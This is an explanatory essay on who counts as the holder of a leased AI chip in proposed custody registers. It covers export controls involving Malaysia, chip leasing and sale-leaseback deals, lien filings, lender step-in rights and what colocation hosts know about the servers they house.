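# Who holds a leased AI chip: leasing, colocation and compute resale in chip custody records

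## The companies that stand behind one AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor built to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. A chip's custody record is a register entry that shows who holds the chip and where it is. Researchers have proposed such registers for several years, and in December 2026 the Malaysian government asked the United States for information that could be used to build one.

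A company that wanted computing power used to buy chips and put them in its own building. Now a finance company may own a chip, a cloud company may lease it, a third firm may house it, and a reseller may rent it out to users the other companies don't know. If a register has room for only one name per chip, whoever keeps it has to choose which of these companies to list as the holder.

### Why governments and researchers want the record

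The most pressing reason is export control. The United States restricts who may receive advanced AI chips, especially in China, through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Since 19 November 2026, the EAR have required a licence to send these chips to Malaysia or transfer them within the country, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

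Malaysia has said it will help enforce US controls, but its officials lack the records. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that on 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and that he had asked Washington for a list. His government had also ordered the operators of 117 approved data-center projects not to host seven companies on the US trade blacklist, lease capacity to them or do business with them. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that weeks earlier the minister had suggested a law that would let the state monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips.

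A list of importers would help, though perhaps less than the minister hopes. It would show who brought a chip through customs on a given day, but not whether the chip was later sold, rented or moved to another building. Trade statistics are even less specific. Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry, compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024–25 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap gives investigators a reason to look further, but the figures record only the value of goods crossing the border, so they contain no company names or serial numbers.

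US inspectors have a similar problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides export control checks into three questions: whether chips are still where they should be, whether the companies that acquire or access them are legitimate, and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. Even to check location, an inspector needs a record of which chips should be at a site, because they can learn little from serial numbers alone. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments rather than current stock, and the EAR's general recordkeeping rule does not cover inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald point to an exception in BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme, under which data centers approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

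A chip's location is also no longer enough to tell whether it concerns the US government. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A chip can therefore concern the government because of who has logged in to it, even if it never leaves its rack and neither its owner nor the company housing it has done anything wrong.

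Researchers also want to use chip records to verify future rules on training very large models. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips at random and compare each chip's own activity log with what its owner has declared. This requires a complete directory of chips and owners, because inspectors would never pick a chip from a secret stockpile. A developer might instead try to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites. That is less efficient than using one big cluster, so it takes more chips in total, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a register covering most of the world's stock would be hard to evade in this way. The paper concedes that the developer could get some of the extra chips from older hardware that was never registered.

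### What a custody record would contain

A record needs at least a serial number, a holder, a place and the date of the last change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add the chip's ownership history, its declared end use and every transfer between organisations or across borders, beginning at the factory. The small number of plants makes it easier to start there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fewer than two dozen could make sufficiently advanced chips as of 2023. It compares the register to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material and considers it feasible in the near term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a register would take less than a year.

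Those estimates seem right for building the database, but filling it in is harder. Even a serial number can be wrong, because its sticker can end up on another machine. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. Shavit relies instead on an identifier burned into the chip, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, suggests adding a physical one during production. Sastry and colleagues also raise privacy as an open question and suggest limiting tracking to certain chips or to large volumes.

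Dating a change is also difficult because somebody must vouch for the date. A forum proposal, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, would have the buyer confirm every sale, because a seller could otherwise claim to have sold chips that it still had. This check is sensible for sales, but a lease, relocation or rental has no buyer to confirm it.

The proposals do not agree on the holder. Sastry and colleagues would have producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* refers to mandatory reporting of possession. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* places the duty on "AI chip owners / data center operators", without settling which of them must report when they are different companies. Shavit's paper shows why this did not look like a problem in 2023. It assumes that data-center operators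 buy most of these chips and are well placed to track them and report transfers. When the buyer is also the operator, the duty falls on the same company under either term.

At least one proposal separates who owns a chip from where it is kept. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let companies keep ownership of their chips but require them to house the chips in monitored facilities, if necessary ones that belong to someone else.

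### Five relationships to a chip

If a university pays cash for a GPU server and runs it in its own basement, the university owns the server, houses it, decides what it does and uses it, and no bank has a claim on it. In the commercial market, up to five parties can split these roles.

*Title* is legal ownership. The title holder is the person or company that owns the chip, even if someone else has it and the owner has never seen it.

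*Physical custody* means having the chip in a building one controls. The custodian is often a colocation host, a firm that rents out space, power and cooling for servers that others own. The host's staff can unplug and remove a machine, but they may not have a password for it or know what it is computing.

*Operational control* is the power to decide what the chip runs, for whom, and whether it moves. A neocloud, a newer type of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, typically has this power over chips it leases. The power can also be split between a cloud company and its customer. If a customer rents a whole physical server and takes over its operating system, the customer decides what the server runs, but the cloud company can still ship it to another city.

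*Use* means running one's own work on the chip. A user may be in another country and may rent the chip for an hour. Users neither own nor house the chip, but the November rule is about them.

*A lender's claim*, or security interest, lets a lender seize the equipment if the borrower does not repay the loan. Until then the lender has little to do with the chips. After a default, it may instead use contractual "step-in" rights to take over a failing company's role or bring in a replacement. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure*, a law firm's briefing on the financing of AI chips, lists step-in rights among the terms that parties should examine before they sign. According to the briefing, lenders often ask whether they are lending against the hardware or against the customer contract that pays for it. A lender's position may therefore depend on documents that don't describe any particular chip.

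*Custodian of record* is a working term, with no settled legal meaning, for the one party that a register names as answerable for a chip. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), that party is the latest holder in the chain, who bears the responsibility if someone diverts the chip. This gives every company along the chain a motive to detect and discourage diversion, but it works only on a company that can find out what is happening to the chip. A title holder may not know which rack its chips are in, and a host may not know who uses them.

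### How Epoch AI decides who is an owner

Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of who owns the world's AI chips, and its rules show how much judgement it takes to decide who counts as an owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of global AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI model developers, get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies.

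For those figures, Epoch AI attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". It aims to describe which companies control computing power and advises against using the figures to work out any company's assets. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. When a technology company shares ownership with outside investors, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (SPV, a company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them), Epoch AI may still credit the chips to the technology company. It cites some xAI data centers as a current example and Meta's Hyperion as a future one. When a company pledges chips as collateral for a loan, Epoch AI still credits them to that company.

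Epoch AI's rules count Meta as an owner but not OpenAI, although both companies pay to use equipment that belongs at least partly to someone else. Each choice is reasonable for the purpose, but the two are hard to reconcile. Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for its data-center project in Louisiana, the site of Hyperion, and according to Clifford Chance it has a four-year lease with four-year renewals. OpenAI rents from Oracle. The distinction is presumably based on control, since Meta has a site to itself, whereas OpenAI buys a service from a company that runs the machines. That is fair at the extremes, but there are contracts of every size and length between the lease of a whole campus and an hour on one GPU, and it is not obvious where a renter would start to count as an owner.

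Capacity can also be rented more than once, which adds to the difficulty. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so two cloud companies stand between the title holder and the user. Epoch AI treats this as capacity that Microsoft uses but does not own.

The underlying evidence is also indirect. Epoch AI works mainly from chip vendors' revenue, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending, and it does not receive serial numbers. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors and books revenue on delivery to that first customer, so a chip can enter the count weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The dataset does not cover the country where a chip is located. Its figure for Chinese companies, just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excludes chips they rent abroad. These omissions are reasonable in a study of which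 companies dominate the industry, but an export-control officer would need nearly all of the missing information.

### A worked example: 1,024 chips in Malaysia

Suppose a data center in Malaysia contains 1,024 Nvidia H100s in 128 standard eight-chip servers. A finance vehicle, F, owns the chips, has borrowed to pay for them, and leases them to a neocloud, N. N keeps them in the building of a colocation host, H, and rents some of them in blocks to a reseller, R. R rents that computing capacity on to its own customers, who run the work.

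| Relationship | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Title | F |
| Physical custody | H |
| Operational control | N, and R in part for the blocks that it rents |
| Use | R's customers |
| Lender's claim | The lender to F |

This cluster is modest by industry standards but large enough to concern the US government. The EAR measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 in its usual server form scores about 15,800, so the cluster totals about 16 million, above the 12 million that Morrison Foerster gives as the threshold in the new remote-access rule. Epoch AI's method would probably credit all 1,024 chips to N, then count them under "Other", a residual category that includes most neoclouds. F, H, R and the lender would not appear. A list of importers might name N, or a distributor whose involvement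 ended long ago.

Six events could change someone's relationship to these chips. Only the move to another host requires physically moving a server. Whether US law treats any of the six as a transfer is a separate question from whether a register should record it.

1. N, which bought the chips with its own money, sells them to F and leases them back the same day. (This is how F came to own them; the other events start from the arrangement in the table.)
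2. N moves the chips out of H's building and into another host's.
3. N rents a further block of the chips to R.
4. R signs a customer whose parent company is Chinese.
5. N defaults on its payments, and the lender steps in.
6. The lease ends, and F lets the chips to a different company.

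## Leasing and sale-leaseback: the owner changes and the chip stays

A cloud company that wants a cluster like the one in Malaysia needs tens of millions of dollars before the cluster earns anything. It can borrow the money and buy the chips itself, or a financier can buy them and charge it rent. Either way, the chips go to the same building and do the same work. Matt Dunn, a partner at Clifford Chance, says US data-center developers want their assets to stay put "while allowing ownership and financing arrangements to move around them". Financiers now use the same approach for the chips inside the data centers.

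### How a finance vehicle leases out chips

The financier normally sets up an SPV for each deal. The lenders then have a claim on one set of chips and one lease, and the failure of some unrelated business is less likely to drag those assets into a bankruptcy. The deal runs as follows:

1. Investors put some money into the SPV, and the SPV borrows the rest.
2. The SPV buys the chips and becomes their title holder.
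3. It leases them to an operator for a fixed term.
4. The operator pays rent. The SPV pays its lenders first and passes what is left to its investors.
5. When the lease ends, the SPV still owns the chips and can sell them or lease them again.

Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a one-page summary of a February 2026 deal, describes an SPV of this kind. Apollo, an asset manager, led $3.5 billion of lending to it, and Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, led $1.9 billion of investment. The SPV spent the $5.4 billion on GPUs and leased them for five years to SpaceX, which had just acquired the AI developer xAI.

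Apollo had already announced a deal in January with the same two totals and with Nvidia among the investors (*GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center*, 2026). The two deals were probably separate, since SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, lists three leases from Valor, dated October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. Apollo doesn't give the number of chips in either announcement. Someone compiling a register from such announcements could easily record two purchases as one.

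The February deal seems to match the lease that SpaceX dates to January. The parties amended that lease on 18 February 2026, and the SPV's notes fall due exactly five years later. SpaceX will pay about $6.6 billion in rent. If it pays this in five equal annual instalments, and the SPV repays its 7.375% notes in the same way, the lenders would receive about $860 million a year and the investors about $460 million. The investors would earn roughly 7% a year, slightly less than the lenders' rate, while taking more of the risk.

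This calculation is rough and leaves out fees and taxes, but it suggests that the investors expect the chips to be worth something in 2031. If the SPV sold them for a fifth of their original price, the return would rise to about 18%. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, described this part of the deal in Apollo's January announcement as "upside through ownership of the compute assets".

Both deals use a triple-net lease, an arrangement from commercial property in which the lessee pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The owner therefore needs no technicians and no office near the chips. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries also guarantees the payments, so the lenders rely on SpaceX's finances at least as much as on the hardware. The owner can tell from the rent that its tenant is able to pay, but it learns which rack a chip is in only if the lease obliges the tenant to report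 it.

### Residual value and Nvidia's financing platforms

A leased chip's residual value is what it is worth when the lease ends, and nobody has much experience estimating this for AI hardware. The law firm BCLP argues in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) that it depends on whether a customer will still pay for the capacity, rather than whether the machines still work. That depends on what work the old chips suit, what it costs to reconfigure them, and whether there is a site with enough power to run them.

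Nvidia is more optimistic in a blog post on chip financing. It points out that customers still rent its 2020 chip, the A100, and that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia has an obvious interest in persuading financiers that its products last. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*, another law firm's analysis, warns that these prices come from a period of exceptionally strong demand, and that more efficient AI models could reduce the need for older chips.

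In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to bring far more money into such deals. The six firms would set up financing platforms to help AI labs, cloud companies and other businesses obtain Nvidia systems. The agreements were preliminary memorandums of understanding, and the partnerships were subject to final agreements, according to the joint press release that Brookfield published. Nvidia says the platforms are designed to mobilise over $500 billion of third-party capital over time, and that this is not a single fund or a commitment to any one customer.

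Nvidia might also bear some of the risk that the chips lose value. It says it "may" provide residual-value support for up to 25% of an opportunity, in some cases and after assessing each project. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this much more strongly, as a commitment that leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease. The difference matters to a lender because Nvidia's wording allows anything from no support to $250 million on a $1 billion project, while the law firm's version would guarantee, in every deal, that $1 billion of chips stayed worth at least $250 million.

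Another chipmaker, Broadcom, has accepted a similar risk. The trade publication Capacity describes a $35 billion chip-leasing vehicle for Anthropic, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, in which Broadcom covers certain shortfalls for senior noteholders. A manufacturer that gives such support doesn't have title to the chips or possess them, but it has a financial reason to care about their condition years after selling them. It might therefore ask for inspection reports that a manufacturer would not normally see.

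### Sale-leaseback, and why accountants and lawyers can name different owners

In a sale-leaseback, an operator sells chips it already has to a financier for cash and signs a lease for them at the same time. The financier becomes the title holder and the operator becomes the lessee. The chips can keep running where they are, and their users may never hear about the sale. The operator gets back most of the money it had tied up in the hardware and repays it with interest through the rent.

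Whether an accountant will accept this as a sale depends partly on the kind of lease. Under US accounting rules, a finance lease gives the lessee most of the benefits and burdens of ownership, while an operating lease is closer to an ordinary rental. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any of several tests. One is that it covers most of the equipment's remaining useful life, and another is that the rent, discounted to its value today, is worth nearly as much as the equipment. Discounted at the 7.375% rate on the SPV's notes, five equal payments totalling $6.6 billion are worth about $5.4 billion, the full price of the chips.

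When the leaseback is a finance lease, the seller hasn't given up enough for the deal to count as a sale in accounting terms, so it keeps the equipment on its books and records the financier's money as debt. SpaceX accounts for its October and January deals with Valor this way, as "failed" sale-leasebacks. It still lists the equipment from the October deal as its own property, and at the end of 2025 it recorded about $4.5 billion of debt to Valor for that equipment. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* that the auditor, PwC, insisted on this treatment because the xAI subsidiary kept effective control of the chips, which made Valor much like an ordinary lender.

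Meta got the opposite result in Louisiana. According to Clifford Chance, the lease's short, renewable term and a guaranteed residual value helped Meta treat it as an operating lease. Contracts with similar economic purposes can therefore put an asset on different companies' books, depending on how lawyers draft them.

The xAI subsidiary may never have held title. SpaceX calls the January deal a sale-leaseback, which suggests that its subsidiary had the chips first and sold them, but Apollo describes an SPV that buys GPUs directly from the manufacturer. These descriptions could both be accurate. Under US accounting rules, a lessee can be a seller if it controlled the equipment before the lease began, even if it never had legal title. The subsidiary might, for example, have ordered the servers and then handed the purchase over to the SPV. Whoever keeps a chip register would need to know which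 happened, because ownership changes after delivery only if the subsidiary owned the chips first.

A court deciding who owned the chips would use legal tests instead. In the United States these come from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law that the states have adopted with some variations. Under the UCC, a contract labeled a lease is a secured loan if, for example, the lessee can't cancel it and can buy the equipment at the end for a token sum. The lessee then owns the equipment, and the lessor has only a security interest in it. The question tends to come up in bankruptcy, when several creditors want the same machines. A register that lists the title holder named in the lease might then need correcting, because the entry was wrong from the start.

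### Nvidia's deal with Lambda

The press also uses "leaseback" for a deal in which the original owner did not keep possession of the chips. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent chips from Lambda, a neocloud in which it had invested. According to The Information's *Nvidia to Pay $1.5 Billion to Rent Back Its Own Chips*, one contract covered 10,000 chips for $1.3 billion over four years, and another 8,000 for $200 million over an unspecified period. Tom's Hardware described Nvidia as leasing back its own GPUs and noted that Lambda had bought them.

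In *Nvidia's Chip Round-Trip Deals*, Peers describes how Nvidia invests in startups that buy its chips and then rents the chips from them. In a true sale-leaseback, the seller has been using the equipment, sells it to raise money and keeps using it. Nvidia sold these chips to Lambda in the ordinary course of business and then rented them as a customer. Lambda owns and runs the machines. Critics have good reason to worry that Lambda's supplier is also its investor and largest customer, but those worries concern Lambda's revenue. For a custody record, the arrangement is a normal cloud rental in which the customer is also the chip supplier. An official who took the word "leaseback" literally might wrongly conclude that the chips had never left Nvidia.

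Reports also disagree about the quantity. The Information counted 10,000 chips, whereas The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips* refers to 10,000 servers. The price suggests that the units were chips. Spread over four years, $1.3 billion comes to about $3.70 an hour for each of 10,000 units. If each unit were a standard eight-chip server, Nvidia would be paying less than 50 cents an hour per chip, far below the $1.70 that the Next Web article gives for an H100 in October 2025. A register that relied on news reports could miscount the chips by a factor of eight.

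### Who may move, sublet or inspect leased chips

A lease gives the lessee possession and use of the chip for the whole term. The SPV, as owner, keeps only the powers that the contract reserves, so ownership alone doesn't entitle it to take the chip back. Equipment leases commonly name the site and forbid the lessee to move the equipment without the owner's written consent. They usually let the owner inspect the equipment after giving notice, and they may require labels that identify the owner. If the SPV has borrowed money, its loan agreement may require it to get the lender's consent before approving a move.

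Under terms like these, several companies should know about a planned move in advance, which would make lease contracts a useful source for a register. But the lessee can still move the chips without the owner's consent, and the owner will find out only if someone reports the move or the owner checks. The owner can then sue for breach of contract or end the lease.

A lessee can't pass on more rights than it has, so a sublease normally depends on the master lease. Micromart's *Sub-lease Agreement*, an equipment contract unrelated to AI, makes the sublease subject to the master lease. It also provides that the original lessor keeps title even if someone fixes the equipment to a building. A chip owner would want the same protection in a data center, where its servers are bolted into someone else's racks.

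Renting computing time to a customer is harder to classify, because the customer may get no right to any particular machine. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing capacity to Anthropic until May 2029, although either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. If any of Valor's chips serve that contract, their user has changed while their owner, location and lessee have stayed the same. A clause against subletting might cover this, depending on how the parties defined the word. The question matters more for a neocloud, whose whole business is letting other people use the equipment.

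Inspection also depends on the contract. Alongside the equipment leases, SpaceX mentions sublease and "access" agreements with Valor. Owners generally need an access agreement when their property sits in a building they don't control. A lease may also let the operator replace chips during the term. Pinsent Masons advises businesses to check whether they can swap older chips for newer ones, and on what financial terms. Each swap changes which serial numbers belong to the lease, so the list the parties signed at the start becomes unreliable unless somebody updates it.

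### What a public lien filing shows

In the United States, Article 9 of the UCC has long governed security interests in movable property, including servers. The borrower signs an agreement giving the lender a claim on specified collateral, and the lender then files a short public notice called a financing statement. Filing protects the lender against most rival creditors, and the first lender to file is usually paid first.

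A financing statement needs very little information:

| Question about a chip | What the filing contains |
|---|---|
| Who has borrowed against it? | The borrower's legal name |
| Who has a claim on it? | The name of the lender or its representative |
| Which chips are they? | A description that can be as broad as "all assets", with no need for serial numbers |
| Where are they? | Nothing, unless the lender chooses to include it |
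| Who runs or uses them? | Nothing |

The system exists to warn other lenders, and a short notice is enough for that. A bank that finds a filing against a company knows to ask questions before it lends. The details are in the loan documents, which are private. Under the UCC, a borrower can ask its lender to confirm a list of the collateral, but the general public has no such right.

Where the lender files also doesn't depend on where the chip is. For a US company, the lender normally files in the state where the borrower is incorporated. If F, the finance vehicle in the Malaysian example, were a Delaware company, the lender would file the notice in Delaware. N could then move all 1,024 chips to another building or another country without the lender having to amend the notice. Malaysia's register of charges over company property is also organised by company rather than by machine.

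The index lists borrowers, so nobody can look up a chip. This makes it less useful against one risk that worries financial regulators. The Next Web reports that the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned in June 2026 about chipmakers that invest in their own customers. It said that the terms of such deals are poorly disclosed, "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". Suppose N's bank has a claim on all of N's assets, and F's lender on all of F's. If N and F both present the same server as their own, the two filings will be under different names with nothing to connect them. A careful lender would compare serial numbers and ask for proof of purchase, but it would have to get both from the companies.

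Even the right name to search under can be hard to find. Lambda's $917 million loan, which The Next Web links to Lambda's business with Nvidia, has two borrowers, Lambda Compute II LLC and Lambda Cloud Canada Inc. A search under only the parent company's legal name could miss a filing against Lambda Compute II, and a filing against the Canadian borrower would normally be in a Canadian register.

Filings can mislead about ownership, too. A chip owner that grants an ordinary lease often files a notice against its lessee as a precaution, in case a court later decides that the lease was a loan. An outsider who finds the notice may not be able to tell whether the company it was filed against owns the chips or rents them. Filings are also an unreliable guide to when a loan began or ended. A lender may file before it has lent anything, and the notice can stay on the register after the borrower has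 repaid, because for business loans the lender generally has to remove it only when the borrower asks. A notice that isn't removed lapses after five years unless the lender renews it.

A filing could still be useful to an investigator, because it might be the only public document that connects an obscure SPV with its lender, and either of them may hold a list of serial numbers. But a custody record should do more than identify whom to ask.

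### What lenders check

Lenders have a reason to track the chips, since they lose money if the collateral disappears, but how closely they do so depends on where they expect repayment to come from. Clifford Chance describes lenders that build live monitoring into their deals, with triggers that can stop further lending or speed up repayment. The monitoring covers service levels and delivery, because a customer may be entitled to withhold payment if the service deteriorates. A neocloud could meet all of those targets from a different building without changing the lender's figures.

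A lender that depends on the hardware has more reason to count it. Equipment loans often allow the lender to send an examiner, who compares a list with the machines on the floor. The visit gives better evidence of custody than a filing or rent payments. However, the examiner may check only a sample, and the result is confidential and describes a single day. The borrower also needs the host's cooperation to let the examiner in.

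The terms of a loan can further reduce the lender's reason to track the chips. Lambda's loan runs for 4.4 years, and The Next Web reports that Lambda must repay it gradually instead of in a lump sum at the end. The lenders therefore have less money at risk as the chips age, and less reason to keep checking on them. Once the borrower has repaid the loan, the lenders have no reason to know where the chips are, though the chips may have years of useful life left.

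### The three financing events in the Malaysian example

Three of the six events in the example are changes in finance or leasing. The table gives the usual position in property law, but the contracts between the parties could change the last column.

| Event | Who owns the chips | Who has physical custody | Who can order a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. N sells to F and leases back | N before the sale, F after it | H throughout | N, but after the sale usually only with F's consent |
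| 5. N defaults and the lender steps in | F, until the lender sells the chips | H, unless someone removes them | The lender, or an operator acting with its approval |
| 6. The lease ends and F lets to a new company | F throughout | H, unless the new lessee wants another site | F between leases, then the new lessee with F's consent |

**Event 1.** Title can pass without delivery. Under both US and Malaysian sales law, the parties can agree when title to identified goods passes, so N and F can transfer title to 128 servers by signing a contract that lists them. That list, probably with serial numbers and an address, may be the best custody record that anyone in the chain produces, but it is private and accurate only for the day they sign it.

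F takes a risk by leaving its new property with the seller. N still looks like the owner to anyone who visits the data center, and a dishonest N might try to sell or pledge the chips again. N may also have pledged them before the sale, and under Article 9 a lender's claim generally follows equipment to its new owner unless the lender agreed to release the claim. F would therefore search the filings against N before paying and ask any earlier lender for a release.

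**Event 5.** N owes rent to F, and F owes loan payments to the lender. The lender did not lend to N, so it acts either through F's rights under the lease or through separate contracts, called direct agreements, that it signed in advance. BCLP expect direct agreements to be central to chip financing. These agreements can give the lender step-in rights and a right to cure a default, for instance by paying N's overdue hosting fees before H cuts off the power.

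None of this changes the title holder. If F's parent company has pledged its shares in F to the lender, the lender might even take control of the chips by taking over F itself. F would still hold title and remain the registered owner, but different people would make its decisions. A register would show this change only if it also recorded who controlled each owner.

Seizing the chips is the more drastic option. Article 9 allows a US lender to repossess equipment after a default without going to court, as long as it doesn't breach the peace, and to disable equipment where it stands. For chips in Malaysia, the lender would also have to consider Malaysian law, and it would need H to let it in. If N were in bankruptcy, a court might temporarily stop F and the lender from acting.

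The lender has commercial reasons to avoid a seizure anyway. BCLP argue that the asset worth financing is the whole system around the chip, including the power, cooling, networking, software rights, customer contracts and a competent operator, rather than the chip alone. Seized servers come with none of these, so the lender will probably recover more if another company takes over the running cluster.

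The possible need to replace an operator that defaults affects how engineers and lawyers design clusters. Nvidia promotes its systems to investors partly by saying that another customer, cloud company or operator can use them, because they share an architecture the whole industry knows. A replacement operator also needs the administrator passwords, the network settings and the right to use the software, and BCLP lists access to software and data among the things lenders need. If the parties have prepared well, the new operator can take over with little disruption and without moving any servers. An inspector counting the chips would find them all in place and see no sign that a different company now decided who used them. The defaulting company might also take the logs showing who had used the chips before, unless the step-in agreement covered those logs.

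In **Event 6**, the owner stays the same, but almost everyone else may change. N's right to the chips ends. R's rights came from N, so they normally end too, unless F or the new lessee agrees to keep R as a customer. The new lessee needs its own contract with H or must move the chips. Pinsent Masons advise the parties to settle in the lease who is responsible for export compliance, since it may be unclear how the rules treat chips that go to a new lessee.

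There may also be a gap between the two leases. During that time only F has the right to decide what happens to the chips, but F may be a company in another country that has no employees and has never had login access to them. H still has the servers but no longer has a customer to give it instructions. If F's manager hires a broker to find a new tenant, the broker may know more about the chips' condition and location than F does, although it has no legal relationship to them.

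## Colocation: the host that houses chips it does not own

H, the host in the Malaysian example, has a contract with N but not with F, which owns the 128 servers, or R, which rents some of them. How much of the building N rents largely determines what H can learn about the servers and whether it can stop one from leaving.

### From a whole building to a single shelf

| What the tenant rents | Who usually controls access | What the host can usually see |
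|---|---|---|
| A whole building | The tenant, often with its own guards and loading dock | The state of the building, and perhaps its power use |
| A data hall or suite | The host at the building's entrance, the tenant at the door of the room | People and deliveries entering and leaving the building |
| A locked cage in a shared hall | The host up to the cage, the tenant inside it | The same, plus the outside of the machines |
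| A cabinet, or a few shelves in one | The host up to the cabinet door | The same, and often which cabinet a visitor came to work on |

A tenant that leases a whole building and guards it has physical custody of its own chips, and the host is little more than a landlord. At four servers per cabinet, N's cluster would fill 32 cabinets, so N would more likely rent a large cage or a small hall than a whole building.

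Whole-building tenants normally sign a lease, which gives them rights in the property, while smaller tenants often get only a licence, which is permission to use the space. Equinix, a large colocation company, uses a licence for its US federal customers and decides where in the building each customer's space will be. 365 Data Centers' *Policies & Procedures* allows the host to move a customer's equipment to comparable space, normally with fifteen days' notice, although the company calls such moves extremely rare. A server's rack number can therefore change even if neither its owner nor its operator chose to move it.

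The host may itself be a tenant, and the customer may deal with it through another company. The computer maker HPE sells a service that it delivers in Digital Realty's buildings, and the customer gets one agreement, one point of contact and one invoice. A register's host field should name the company that controls physical access to the building, which may not be the company that bills the customer.

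### What a host knows about its tenants' machines

A host knows which company signed its contract, but that company may not own the machines. Equinix defines a customer's equipment as anything the customer or its authorised people have "provided, owned or controlled". N could install F's servers under that definition without mentioning F.

The host also knows roughly how much power a tenant uses, because it has to bill for the electricity or at least prevent overloads. The *Colocation Policies* of Steadfast, a small host, allow it to disable equipment that keeps drawing too much power from a circuit. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so N's cluster could draw around 1.3 megawatts. H could guess from this that it was housing AI hardware, but not which chip model or exactly how many chips. A fall in power use might mean that servers had been removed, or that N's customers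 were running less work on them.

Visitor records are more detailed. According to Equinix's *Platform Security*, visitors and staff need at least two forms of identification, such as a fingerprint and a card, to get in. Equinix puts a camera inside each customer's cage, facing the door, and keeps the footage for a set period. These records show who came and when, and the footage may show what they carried out of the cage.

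Some hosts' technicians can also install, move and label servers. At Equinix they will make an inventory if the tenant asks for one, so the most useful list a host could have may exist only if the tenant has ordered it.

Even that list might not identify the chips. The serial number on the outside of a server identifies only the server, and each of the eight GPUs inside has its own. H could record all 128 server numbers correctly and still have none of the 1,024 GPU numbers that a chip register needs. It would have to get a list of the GPUs in each server from N or the server maker, and that list would go out of date whenever N replaced a faulty GPU.

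Hosts generally know the least about what the machines do. Equinix does not monitor its customers' equipment, and Switch states broadly in its *Abandoned Equipment Policy* that it does not access or manage data on customers' machines. Hosts have a legal interest in describing their role this narrowly, but the description is plausible. H wouldn't notice a change of user either, since N could rent half the cluster to R without anyone visiting the building.

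### How a server leaves the building

Equinix customers normally have to order an outbound shipment 24 hours ahead. According to Equinix's *Outbound Shipments from an IBX* (IBX is its name for its data centers), the person ordering needs permission in the customer's online account. They specify the carrier, the departure date, and the size and number of boxes, and provide an address label. Staff may inspect the shipment and record the serial numbers of equipment worth $1,000 or more, so they ask customers not to seal the boxes beforehand.

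Other hosts have similar rules. Expedient's *Equipment Removal, Shipping, Receiving and Storage Policy* (2014, updated July 2025) requires a ticket one business day ahead. Expedient staff must then verify the quantity, make, model and serial number of everything that leaves, even if someone carries it out through the lobby. 365 Data Centers asks for a removal form at least two days ahead. QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* require all equipment to go through the receiving department, and customers need a pass from security to collect it from the warehouse.

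In each case the host mainly checks that the request comes from someone the tenant has authorised. Equinix does not ask for details of the owner, the lender or an export licence. Even if F's lease forbade N to move the servers without F's consent, H would probably release them, because it wouldn't know about the lease.

The tenant can sometimes avoid even this check. Equinix lets a customer's administrator authorise people to remove hardware without an outbound ticket, but its shipping instructions require an order even when someone carries an item out by hand from the loading dock. *Other operational changes* (2026), an Equinix notice that seems to address newly integrated sites, requires a ticket that a guard verifies. Practice probably varies between buildings, and a Malaysian host may work differently. An official who wanted to rely on a host's removal log would need to know which rules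 the guards at that building follow.

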